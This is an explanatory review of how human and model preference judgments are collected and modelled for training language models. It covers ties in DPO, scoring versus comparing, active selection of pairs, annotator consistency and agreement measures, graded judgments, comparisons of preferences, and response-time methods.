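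Developers often leave near-ties out of training. Chen and colleagues tested this practice with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. Labelling these pairs as ties and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model in the loss did not reduce quality, and it kept the model closer to its original behaviour.

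The models trained only on clear pairs produced erratic reward gaps on new tied pairs. In one setting the gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. The models had learned to prefer one of two nearly equal translations with near certainty. These ties came from an automatic score, so the experiment shows how a model treats near-ties in training but not whether human judges would have called the same pairs equal.

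### Comparing or scoring?

A judge who scores an answer from 0 to 100 seems to provide more information than one who only picks a winner, because two scores can be converted into a comparison but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment either to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

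| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
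| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

In every task, comparing two items was faster and more accurate than scoring each separately, although part of the time saved comes from needing one response instead of two. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The last two tasks have no right answers, so "error" in them means disagreement between participants. For the taglines, which most resemble chatbot answers, comparing was only two percentage points more accurate.

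The experiments measured errors in order, so a score might still be the better measure of size. Suppose a judge's impression of the difference between two answers has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Reported as a number, the impression would carry one unit of information about the score difference. If she reports only which answer seems better, the fraction that remains is Thurstone's weight, Z²/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.64 for two equal answers and 0.07 at a choice rate of 99 per cent. For near-ties, a comparison is therefore more informative than a numerical judgment if asking for a number makes the noise at least 25 per cent larger. At 99 per cent, the noise would have to be almost four times as large.

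Shah and colleagues study the same trade-off for the scores of many items. With both scoring and comparison, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of judgments, so which method is better depends on the noise, not the number of judgments. For comparisons, they could only bound the error from above and below. The upper bound is about 280 times the squared noise per judgment if no item is more than half a noise unit from the average, and about 10,000 times if the limit is one unit. The lower bound is so much smaller that the bounds don't determine exactly when scoring becomes better. They recommend a pilot study with items whose true values are known, which is possible for circles but not for the quality of chatbot answers.

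Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, prove that for many common noise models, including the extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets, showing judges more answers at a time reduces the error only slightly. This holds even though a judge who picks the best of four answers implicitly makes three comparisons. Larger sets help far more under some unusual kinds of noise. The result counts each choice as one observation, although reading four answers takes longer than reading two.

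### Which pairs are worth a judgment?

A developer who can afford only some of the possible comparisons has to decide which pairs to show. Because a reward model applies the same weights to every answer, a judgment on one pair also affects its rewards for others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the model's last layer as a weighted sum of features of the text. If φ_A and φ_B are the lists of features for the two answers, the Fisher information about the weights is

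Σ p(1 − p)(φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ,

summed over the pairs that judges see. A pair is informative if the outcome is uncertain and the answers have very different features. The two requirements conflict, since answers with very different features often have very different rewards. With a single feature, the best compromise is again a choice rate of about 92 per cent, because the relative error of the weight is the same as that of the score difference.

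For many features, they choose the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of this matrix, a standard method called D-optimal design. They compared it with seven alternatives, including picking the pairs closest to a predicted tie or those with the largest predicted reward gaps. Across two datasets and answers from three language models, two versions of D-optimal design gave the most accurate rankings of new answers for the same number of labels. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments did not test how well the methods work with human judges who tire or disagree.

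Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that if the only aim is to predict every winner, a developer can ignore the remaining uncertainty in a reward gap once its direction is clear. Suppose one estimated gap is 3 ± 2 and another is 0.3 ± 0.5. D-optimal and similar designs use only the widths of these intervals and would tend to favour the first pair, but only the second has an unknown winner. Their simpler algorithm chooses the pair with the largest half-width minus the size of the estimated gap.

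They illustrate the saving with n unrelated pairs, all with a difference of 1 except one with a small difference ε. Their algorithm needs on the order of n + 1/ε² judgments, while a method that tries to measure every pair equally well needs n/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 200 judgments against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie. With a tied pair, the algorithm that guarantees the right winner for every pair would keep collecting judgments indefinitely.

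Labelling near-ties can also be a poor use of money when the aim is a better chatbot rather than a better measurement. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and tried nine rules for choosing which pair to label. They trained a language model with DPO on each resulting dataset and measured its average improvement on four benchmarks. Their two new rules, which favour large predicted differences in quality, improved the average by 0.127 and 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pairs improved it by 0.046, and pairs chosen for the greatest uncertainty improved it by 0.016. Rules designed to find the best answers also did badly, because they often paired two strong answers.

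The advantage was smaller when they trained reward models on the same data. The two new rules raised accuracy by 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.28 for random pairs and 0.30 for the most uncertain ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute their results to the cleaner labels that large differences produce. This fits the first table, where a judgment at 90 per cent carries about 18 times as many bits about direction as one at 60 per cent. The results do not show that clear pairs are enough to teach fine distinctions, and none of the benchmarks tested for the erratic gaps that Chen and colleagues found on tied pairs.

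A more general rule separates noise in the judgment from uncertainty about the reward model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses InfoGain, which picks the pair whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Suppose two candidate reward models are equally plausible. For one pair of answers, one model predicts that answer A wins 90 per cent of the time and the other predicts 10 per cent. The label then carries 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. For another pair, both models predict 50 per cent. That label is just as unpredictable, but it carries no information about which model is right because both make the same prediction.

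The calculation goes wrong if the judge is biased. Many developers now use language models as judges, and these can have tastes that people don't share. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together. With one parameter for each, the information about the human reward is

A − C²/D,

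where A is the information that the labels would carry if the bias were known, D is the corresponding information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, for example, a preference for accuracy and a bias towards length predict the same labels, and C²/D can cancel A entirely. More labels of this kind would make the estimate look precise without bringing it closer to what people prefer.

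Du and colleagues therefore select pairs by the information that remains after this subtraction, and they give priority to errors that would change the chatbot's behaviour. They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with 17 language models as judges. It reduced the estimated loss from acting on a wrong reward by 29.1 per cent, compared with a similar design that ignored the overlap.

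## How consistent are people when they compare AI answers?

A person who compares the same two AI answers twice may change their preference. Most preference datasets can't show how often this happens, because developers rarely ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, they compared an answer that drew on stored facts about them with one that did not. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same". Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

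Participants preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 per cent. The table groups the pairs by the grade the participant gave the first time.

| First grade | Same answer preferred again | 95% interval | Reliability of one judgment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 0.85 | 0.72–0.91 |

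Reliability here means the probability *p* that a single judgment goes to the answer the person usually prefers. A person can repeat a choice by picking her usual favourite twice or by picking the other answer twice, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)², and therefore p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Reliabilities of 0.71 for "slightly better" and 0.85 for "much better" correspond to score differences of 0.88 and 1.70 on the logistic curve, but the sample is too small to conclude that the second difference is about twice the first. The intervals overlap, and if both grades were equally repeatable, a gap in reliability at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Detecting a gap of this size dependably would take about 150 repeats of each grade, and more if repeats from the same person resemble one another.

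The conversion also assumes that every pair with the same grade has the same *p*. If people were certain about half the pairs and chose at random for the rest, they would repeat 75 per cent of their choices. The conversion would give a *p* of 0.85, although the true average is 0.75. It also assumes that people don't remember their first answers or change their minds. Remembering would raise the agreement, and changing their minds would lower it.

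Ties are a further problem because the formula allows for only two options, and participants had a third, "about the same". A tie on the repeat judgment counts as a failure to prefer the same answer. Ties made up 18 per cent of the judgments in the cleaned main data. If they were equally common among the repeats, leaving them out would raise the two reliabilities to 0.83 and 0.95.

The researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 clear preferences. They left out the "slightly better" judgments, which made up more than half of all the preferences in the cleaned data, because they considered them too inconsistent. The model predicted 72.8 per cent of the clear preferences, which they describe as approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9 per cent. But a model could score higher than that consistency figure. By the conversion above, one that always predicted the person's usual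 favourite would match 85 per cent of single judgments.

### Agreement between people

The same formula applies to two different judges. If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, so a real majority can produce agreement close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people judging which argument was more persuasive agreed 56.0 per cent of the time, the rate expected if every pair of arguments split people 67 to 33. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80 per cent on 300 pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed. Differences between the tasks may explain this gap as much as differences between the judges.

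Researchers often correct for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for luck and 1 for perfect agreement. For grades, they commonly use a quadratic-weighted version that penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. This mixes direction with strength. "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" costs no more than "A slightly better" against "A much better", although only the first two judges disagree about which answer is better.

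In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs that annotators graded on a six-point scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Across subjects, kappa ranges from 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English to 0.897 for programming. These high figures describe the data after filtering. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three grades that agreed most, discarding the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

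A filter like this produces high agreement by itself. If three annotators chose their grades by rolling a die, the filter would discard 72 per cent of the pairs, and the weighted kappa for the rest would be about 0.8. HelpSteer3's annotators clearly did not grade at random, since reward models trained on their judgments scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. But the kappa of 0.890 is weak evidence of how often they disagreed before the filtering.

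The filter also explains a 100 per cent agreement rate in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, which used HelpSteer3 for its test with held-out votes. When the other annotators agreed on a winner and their average grade was 1.5 or less, the held-out annotator chose the same side 96.35 per cent of the time. When their average was higher, the rate was 100 per cent. An average above 1.5 means that at least one annotator gave a 2 or a 3, so a vote for the other answer would have put the grades at least three points apart, and the filter would have removed the pair.

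*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept all the individual annotations in two datasets. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where people rated each answer from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference. The original paper, *HelpSteer2* (2024), reports 0.706 for the helpfulness ratings themselves, after the researchers removed outliers and annotators they did not trust. Part of the gap between 0.389 and 0.706 arises because a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both.

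Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator found the first answer significantly better and another found the second significantly better.

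People can also disagree about whether there is a difference worth reporting. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs and could call a tie. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of judges, was a moderate 0.47. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. (The researchers had already left out a sixth annotator, who agreed less with the others.)

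How annotators use grades can depend on which company hires them. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators gave grades that cluster around "better" in both directions, while another's gave grades that cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, and that the second company's prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers.

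Averages can be stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertisements inside chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them, so a new group of similar annotators would probably give similar averages. This doesn't show that individual annotators agree, because two opposed groups of fixed size would also produce a stable average.

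### What a 55 per cent choice rate can hide

The table shows four groups of 100 people, each of which would give answer A a choice rate of 55 per cent. It assumes that only people with no preference would call a tie.

| The judges | Same person agrees on a repeat | Two people agree | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver and choose A 55% of the time | 50.5% | 50.5% | 0% |
| 55 always choose A, 45 always choose B | 100% | 50.5% | 0% |
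| 57 favour A, 43 favour B, and each picks the favourite 85% of the time | 74.5% | 50.5% | 0% |
| 10 always choose A, 90 have no preference and toss a coin | 55% | 50.5% | 90% |

A dataset with one forced choice per person would look the same in all four cases, and Bradley-Terry would assign the answers a score difference of 0.20. In the third case, however, a typical judge sees a difference of about 1.73 in one direction or the other. That difference doesn't show up in the pooled votes because the two groups nearly cancel out.

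Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices from anonymous judges determine only the overall choice rate. Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent. If each person's average answer is *m*, counting A as +1 and B as −1, and τ is the variance of *m* across people, then

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with herself = τ/2.

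In the third case, two people disagree 49.5 per cent of the time and one person disagrees with herself 25.5 per cent of the time. This 24-point gap gives a τ of 0.48. Repeats alone would not reveal that 90 people in the fourth case have no preference, but a tie option would.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging away noise, personalising the chatbot when disagreement is persistent, and asking for more information when many people have no preference. In simulations, they could reliably choose between these responses only after adding repeat questions and a tie option to the forced choices. The simulations had 512 ordinary votes per pair, far more than real datasets contain, so a developer would probably have to estimate τ for groups of similar pairs. Repeat questions can also mislead if people remember their first answer, and someone who misreads a question the same way twice will appear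 to have a stable preference.

Few studies of AI answers measure both how consistent each person is and how much people agree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both for ratings of how similar two answers are. People were highly consistent when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Agreement between people was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This pattern may not hold for preferences, but it shows that low agreement between people doesn't imply that each person is inconsistent.

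Zhang and colleagues examined examples from both datasets and assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of the MultiPref examples and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste and unclear prompts. This is plausible, since someone who dislikes long answers today will probably dislike them next week. But they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators to judge again, so they did not measure how much of the disagreement would persist.

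Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the opposite view of outliers in *HelpSteer3*, for which they collected written feedback on single answers. They found that when one annotator called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfectly helpful, the outlier tended to be mistaken. Both findings could be right, because a lone low rating is different from an even split over length, but a filter that removes every large disagreement would discard both.

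Reward models are less accurate on questions that divide people. In an early test, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A widely downloaded reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. Correlations tend to be lower when the shares being predicted are all close to one half, but the average error was also larger, at 26 percentage points against 16. Some of the error may come from the annotators, since the shares were only their guesses.

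### Answers made up on the spot

Some judgments may reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on survey research that began with a 1964 study by Philip Converse. In that study, people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. Converse called such responses "non-attitudes". People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and they carry no information about what a person values. The paper distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind and which do carry some of that information.

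The researchers looked for both in PRISM, where people score answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures (such as careless reading), and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

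These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on content to classify the cases. A greeting gives no basis for a strong opinion, so they counted erratic scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Erratic scores for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed preference, since someone could reasonably see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

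In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

They then divided the annotators at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent half reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so the 13-point gap is better evidence that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But the gap could also arise because people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

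Filtering out inconsistent annotators might therefore remove a more permissive view along with the noise. The researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and they leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Consistent annotators may also be judging different things. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a test of repeated judgments.

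An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people often have only a weak sense of which answer they have just chosen. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the page where they explained their choice secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after a swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

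Wu's experiment is stronger evidence about people's reasons than about their preferences. Participants could not see both answers while explaining their choice, so they had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice a swap. Some reported nothing wrong but still wrote explanations that fitted their original choice. Wu did not ask participants to compare the same pairs again, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen differently.

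Answers without a preference behind them still affect the size of the reward gap. If people toss a coin in a third of their judgments, the effect on the data is the same as swapping the winner and loser in a sixth of them. With swaps at a rate ε, a choice rate of *p* becomes

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

When ε is 0.16, a choice rate of 60 per cent falls to 57 per cent and one of 90 per cent falls to 77 per cent. The Bradley-Terry difference falls from 0.41 to 0.27 in the first case and from 2.20 to 1.22 in the second. The winners stay the same, but the larger difference shrinks by 44 per cent and the smaller one by 32 per cent.

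Wu found a similar pattern after randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. The average reward gap halved when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped for one reward model, and when 33 per cent were swapped for a larger one. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the share of pairs in which the reward model picked the right winner fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

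## Do grades, comparisons of comparisons or response times reveal strength better?

A developer who wants more than a vote from each judge can ask for a grade, ask which of two preferences is stronger, or record how long the choice took. Each method can provide some evidence of preference strength even if nobody judges the same pair twice, but depends on its own assumptions about how people judge.

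### Grades depend on the other pairs

A grade shows only the range in which the felt difference between two answers falls. Suppose a judge says "slightly better" when the felt difference is below 1 and "much better" when it is above 1. A pair that feels 0.9 apart then gets the same grade as one that feels 0.1 apart, but a different grade from one that feels 1.1 apart. To turn grades into numbers, a developer has to assume where the border lies, and the simplest statistical models use the same border for every pair.

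The border probably moves. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge each item against the others they have seen, and that their judgments are a compromise between two principles. Under the range principle, each grade covers an equal part of the range from the smallest item to the largest. Under the frequency principle, people use every grade equally often. His formula is

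J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where R is the item's position in the range, from 0 to 1, and F is its position in the ranking, which here means the share of the other items that lie below it. Experiments usually put the weight w at about one half.

Suppose a judge grades five pairs of answers and says "much better" whenever J is above one half. One pair has a felt difference of 1.2 and stays the same while the other four change.

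| Felt differences in the batch | R | F | J | Grade for the 1.2 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, **1.2**, 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Much better |
| 0.2, **1.2**, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Slightly better |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, **1.2**, 5.2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.48 | Slightly better |

In the second batch, the pair no longer gets a high grade because the pairs around it have larger differences. In the third, a single very one-sided pair widens the range of differences, which also lowers the grade.

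Doubling every difference in a batch changes neither R nor F, so the grades stay the same. If a developer's newer models produced answers only half as far apart, judges who followed the theory exactly would say "much better" as often as before. Grades would then show which preferences in a batch are stronger, but it would be unsafe to compare them between batches or between judges who saw different batches.

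Parducci worked with judgments of single items, such as the sizes of squares, so applying his theory to differences between AI answers is an extrapolation. Jastrow's confidence marks even fell once the larger differences were gone, whereas under Parducci's theory a narrower range should have raised them. The scale still depended on the set of differences. Parducci's experiments suggest a partial remedy, since people rely more on the range when the experimenter draws attention to its ends. A developer could show every judge the same examples of a tiny difference and a huge one.

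Grades carry some information about the size of a difference, even though the borders between them move. The simplest extra grade is "can't tell". *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from human preferences, asked people which of two robot behaviours was closer to a stated target, so the researchers knew the right answer. People called about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but no pairs that differed by more than 0.4 on the paper's scale. When they chose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time, even for the most similar pairs. For AI answers, where nobody knows the true difference, the best evidence is the small repeat study described above, in which people repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones.

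### Which preference is stronger?

A judge can avoid the borders between grades by comparing two preferences directly. She sees answers A and B, then answers C and D, and says whether she prefers A to B more strongly than C to D. In perceptual difference scaling, observers answer a similar question about sensations.

Unlike choice rates, comparisons of comparisons can reveal the size of a preference even if the judge never changes her choices. Suppose she ranks three answers A, B, C, and we set A's score at 1 and C's at 0. If her preference for A over B is stronger than her preference for B over C, then B's score must be below 0.5. If we add an answer D that she places exactly halfway between A and C, and she prefers D to B more strongly than B to C, then B's score must be below 0.25. Adding more answers narrows the range further. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel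 Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons determine every score once someone picks a zero point and a unit.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) brought comparisons of comparisons to language models in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trace the idea to MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick published in 1994. MACBETH builds a numerical scale from people's qualitative judgments of how much more attractive one option is than another. Chittepu and colleagues ask only which of two preferences is stronger, and the two may concern different prompts. Under ordinary comparisons, each prompt can have its own unit of preference strength. Comparing preferences across prompts, such as one about recipes and one about legal advice, could help by linking their units.

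Their method changes DPO, which treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Suppose a judge says that the preference for A over B is the stronger one. The method computes the reward gap for each pair and uses the weaker pair's gap as the margin term for the stronger pair:

loss = −ln σ((r_A − r_B) − (r_C − r_D)).

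If the gaps are 1.0 and 0.6, the loss is −ln σ(0.4), or 0.51, and its gradient pushes the stronger pair's gap up with a magnitude of 0.40. Without the margin term, the magnitude would be 0.27. The judgment increases the push until the stronger pair's gap is well above the weaker pair's, but it doesn't set a target for the gap.

With this formula, the model could also reduce the loss by shrinking the weaker gap, or even by reversing the weaker preference. Moving that gap from 0.6 to −0.6 would cut the loss from 0.51 to 0.18 but wrongly teach the model that D is better than C. A "stop-gradient" prevents this by treating the weaker gap as a fixed number during the update, so only the stronger pair changes the model.

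Gaps can also grow without limit, and early versions of the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip the margin term to between 0 and 10. When the model ranks the weaker pair the wrong way round, the gap is negative, so the margin term is set to zero and the loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. They also compute the margin term from a second copy of the model that changes more slowly, so that the target does not change abruptly at every step.

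Only the stronger pair in each comparison changes the model, so the choice of comparisons affects which preferences it learns from. With random sampling, a preference in the weakest tenth is the stronger one in only about 5 per cent of its comparisons. At the default of two comparisons for every preference in the dataset, most of these weak preferences never change the model. Iterative sampling instead matches each preference with two weaker ones, so every preference is the stronger one equally often.

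Chittepu and colleagues tested both on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the answers. They used the difference between two answers' ratings as a stand-in for preference strength, and derived the comparisons of preferences from these differences. The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. Both correlations are between the model's reward gaps and the rating differences. Spearman's measures how well their rank orders agree, and Pearson's measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. They used a larger reward model to determine the win rates against plain DPO.

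| Training method | Right winner | Spearman | Pearson | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed margin term of 1 | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Rating difference as margin term | 71.9% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The 80 per cent accuracy is not evidence that the comparisons help, because the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly when the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones. They suggest that the gain may come mainly from how often this version trains on weak preferences. The win rates and correlations did fall with random labels, so the comparisons contributed something to those.

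Random sampling gave the best correlations, but its Pearson correlation of 0.36 means that the reward gaps account for only 13 per cent of the variation in the rating differences. Its win rate of 62.4 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 61.3 per cent from using the rating differences directly. This is still respectable, because the comparisons contain only the order of those differences. A second, independent reward model ranked the two methods the same way, with win rates of 64.3 and 62.8 per cent.

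In a separate test, the language model GPT-4.1 judged which of two preferences was stronger, using a sample of 5,000 preferences. It called 7.9 per cent of the comparisons ties, which the researchers discarded. Its other choices matched the order of the rating differences 75.4 per cent of the time. The model trained on these choices beat plain DPO 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.9 per cent for the model trained with rating differences as margin terms. The model trained on GPT-4.1's choices picked the right winner in 63.0 per cent of pairs, almost the same as plain DPO's 62.8 per cent.

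The method's largest reported advantage comes from a third experiment, with 7,500 preferences, in which it won 77 per cent of the time and the rating differences won 60 per cent. Reaching 77 per cent required at least four comparisons per preference, and so at least four times as many training examples. With one comparison per preference, random sampling won only 57 per cent of the time. Longer training may therefore explain part of the advantage, although on the full dataset, giving the other methods a second pass through the data did not close the gap.

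No person compared two preferences in any of these experiments. Language models produced the ratings, as well as the labels in the GPT-4.1 test, so the results do not show that people can do the task reliably. Thurstone's model suggests it would be hard, because comparing two preferences involves four fluctuating impressions instead of two. If the impressions are independent and equally noisy, the variance doubles. A judge would identify the better of two answers 0.6 dispersions apart 66 per cent of the time, but the stronger of two preferences that differ by 0.6 only 62 per cent of the time. She would need about twice as many judgments to reach the same certainty, and would have to read four answers for each.

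In *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), judges say which of two pairs is easier to distinguish and then choose a winner only in that pair. This spares them the hardest choices, and the paper reports promising results, particularly in classical control tasks. But the first judgment measures discriminability, which can differ from the size of the preference. The two drafts that differ only in a date would probably count as the easier pair, even if the judge cared far more about the difference between two unlike essays.

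### What a fast choice reveals

Response times can be recorded without asking an extra question. Psychologists have long found that people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger, both in tasks with a right answer, such as picking the larger of two numbers, and in matters of taste, such as choosing a favourite colour.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to remove an assumption about the shape of the noise that every method so far has needed in some form. Without it, a choice rate does not even reveal which option has the higher average value. In the divided crowd described earlier, for example, 60 mild preferences for answer A outvoted 40 strong ones for B.

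One person's changing tastes can have the same effect. In an example from the paper, someone chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. Her appetite for risk varies from day to day, and she takes the certain money 60 per cent of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because her preference for it on adventurous days is much stronger than her preference for the certain money on cautious days.

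In their model, each choice depends on a momentary difference v between the two options. The person chooses A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and she takes less time the further v is from zero. Let p be the choice rate for A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of the A choices and the B choices that take at most t seconds. They prove that A's average value is at least as high as B's if

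F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) F_A(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to interpret. If everyone starts at the same moment, the number who have chosen B must never exceed the number who have chosen A. Suppose the 60 choose A after 10 seconds and the 40, who feel strongly, choose B after 3. At 5 seconds B leads by 40 to 0, so the condition fails and we can't conclude from A's majority that A has the higher average. If the 40 had taken 12 seconds, A would never have been behind, and we could draw that conclusion.

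The proof uses the fact that the average of v can be written as

∫₀^∞ [P(v > x) − P(v < −x)] dx.

People who favour A by more than x are those who chose A before a certain time, and people who favour B by more than x are those who chose B before that same time. Under the condition, the first group is at least as large as the second for every x, so the average difference cannot favour B. This argument does not depend on the shape of the noise or the exact relationship between difference and time. The condition always holds for the better option if the noise is symmetric, as in the usual logistic and normal models, so requiring it loses nothing when those models are right.

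This result identifies the direction of a preference, but to compare strengths, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have to assume symmetric noise. They then find the time within which people made the fastest (1 − p)/p of their choices for the preferred option, where p is the proportion of all choices that went to that option. If people choose A over C 75 per cent of the time, this is the time within which they made the fastest third of their A choices. If they choose B over C 60 per cent of the time, it covers the fastest two thirds of their B choices. A shorter time indicates a stronger preference, so if these times are 4 and 11 seconds, A's advantage over C is larger than B's. It follows that A is better than B, even if nobody has compared them directly.

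The unusual percentile follows from the symmetry. If the average difference is d, momentary differences fall below zero as often as they exceed 2d. Differences above 2d therefore account for 1 − p of all choices, or (1 − p)/p of the choices for the preferred option, so the percentile is the time a person takes when the momentary difference is exactly 2d. An average or median time would not have this property.

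If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, response times can predict the choice rate for an untested pair. In the same example, if the fastest 83 per cent of the B choices against C take at most 22 seconds, and 89 per cent of the A choices against C also take at most 22 seconds, A should beat B in 0.75 × 0.89, or 67 per cent, of judgments. A developer normally has to assume a particular link function to make such a prediction.

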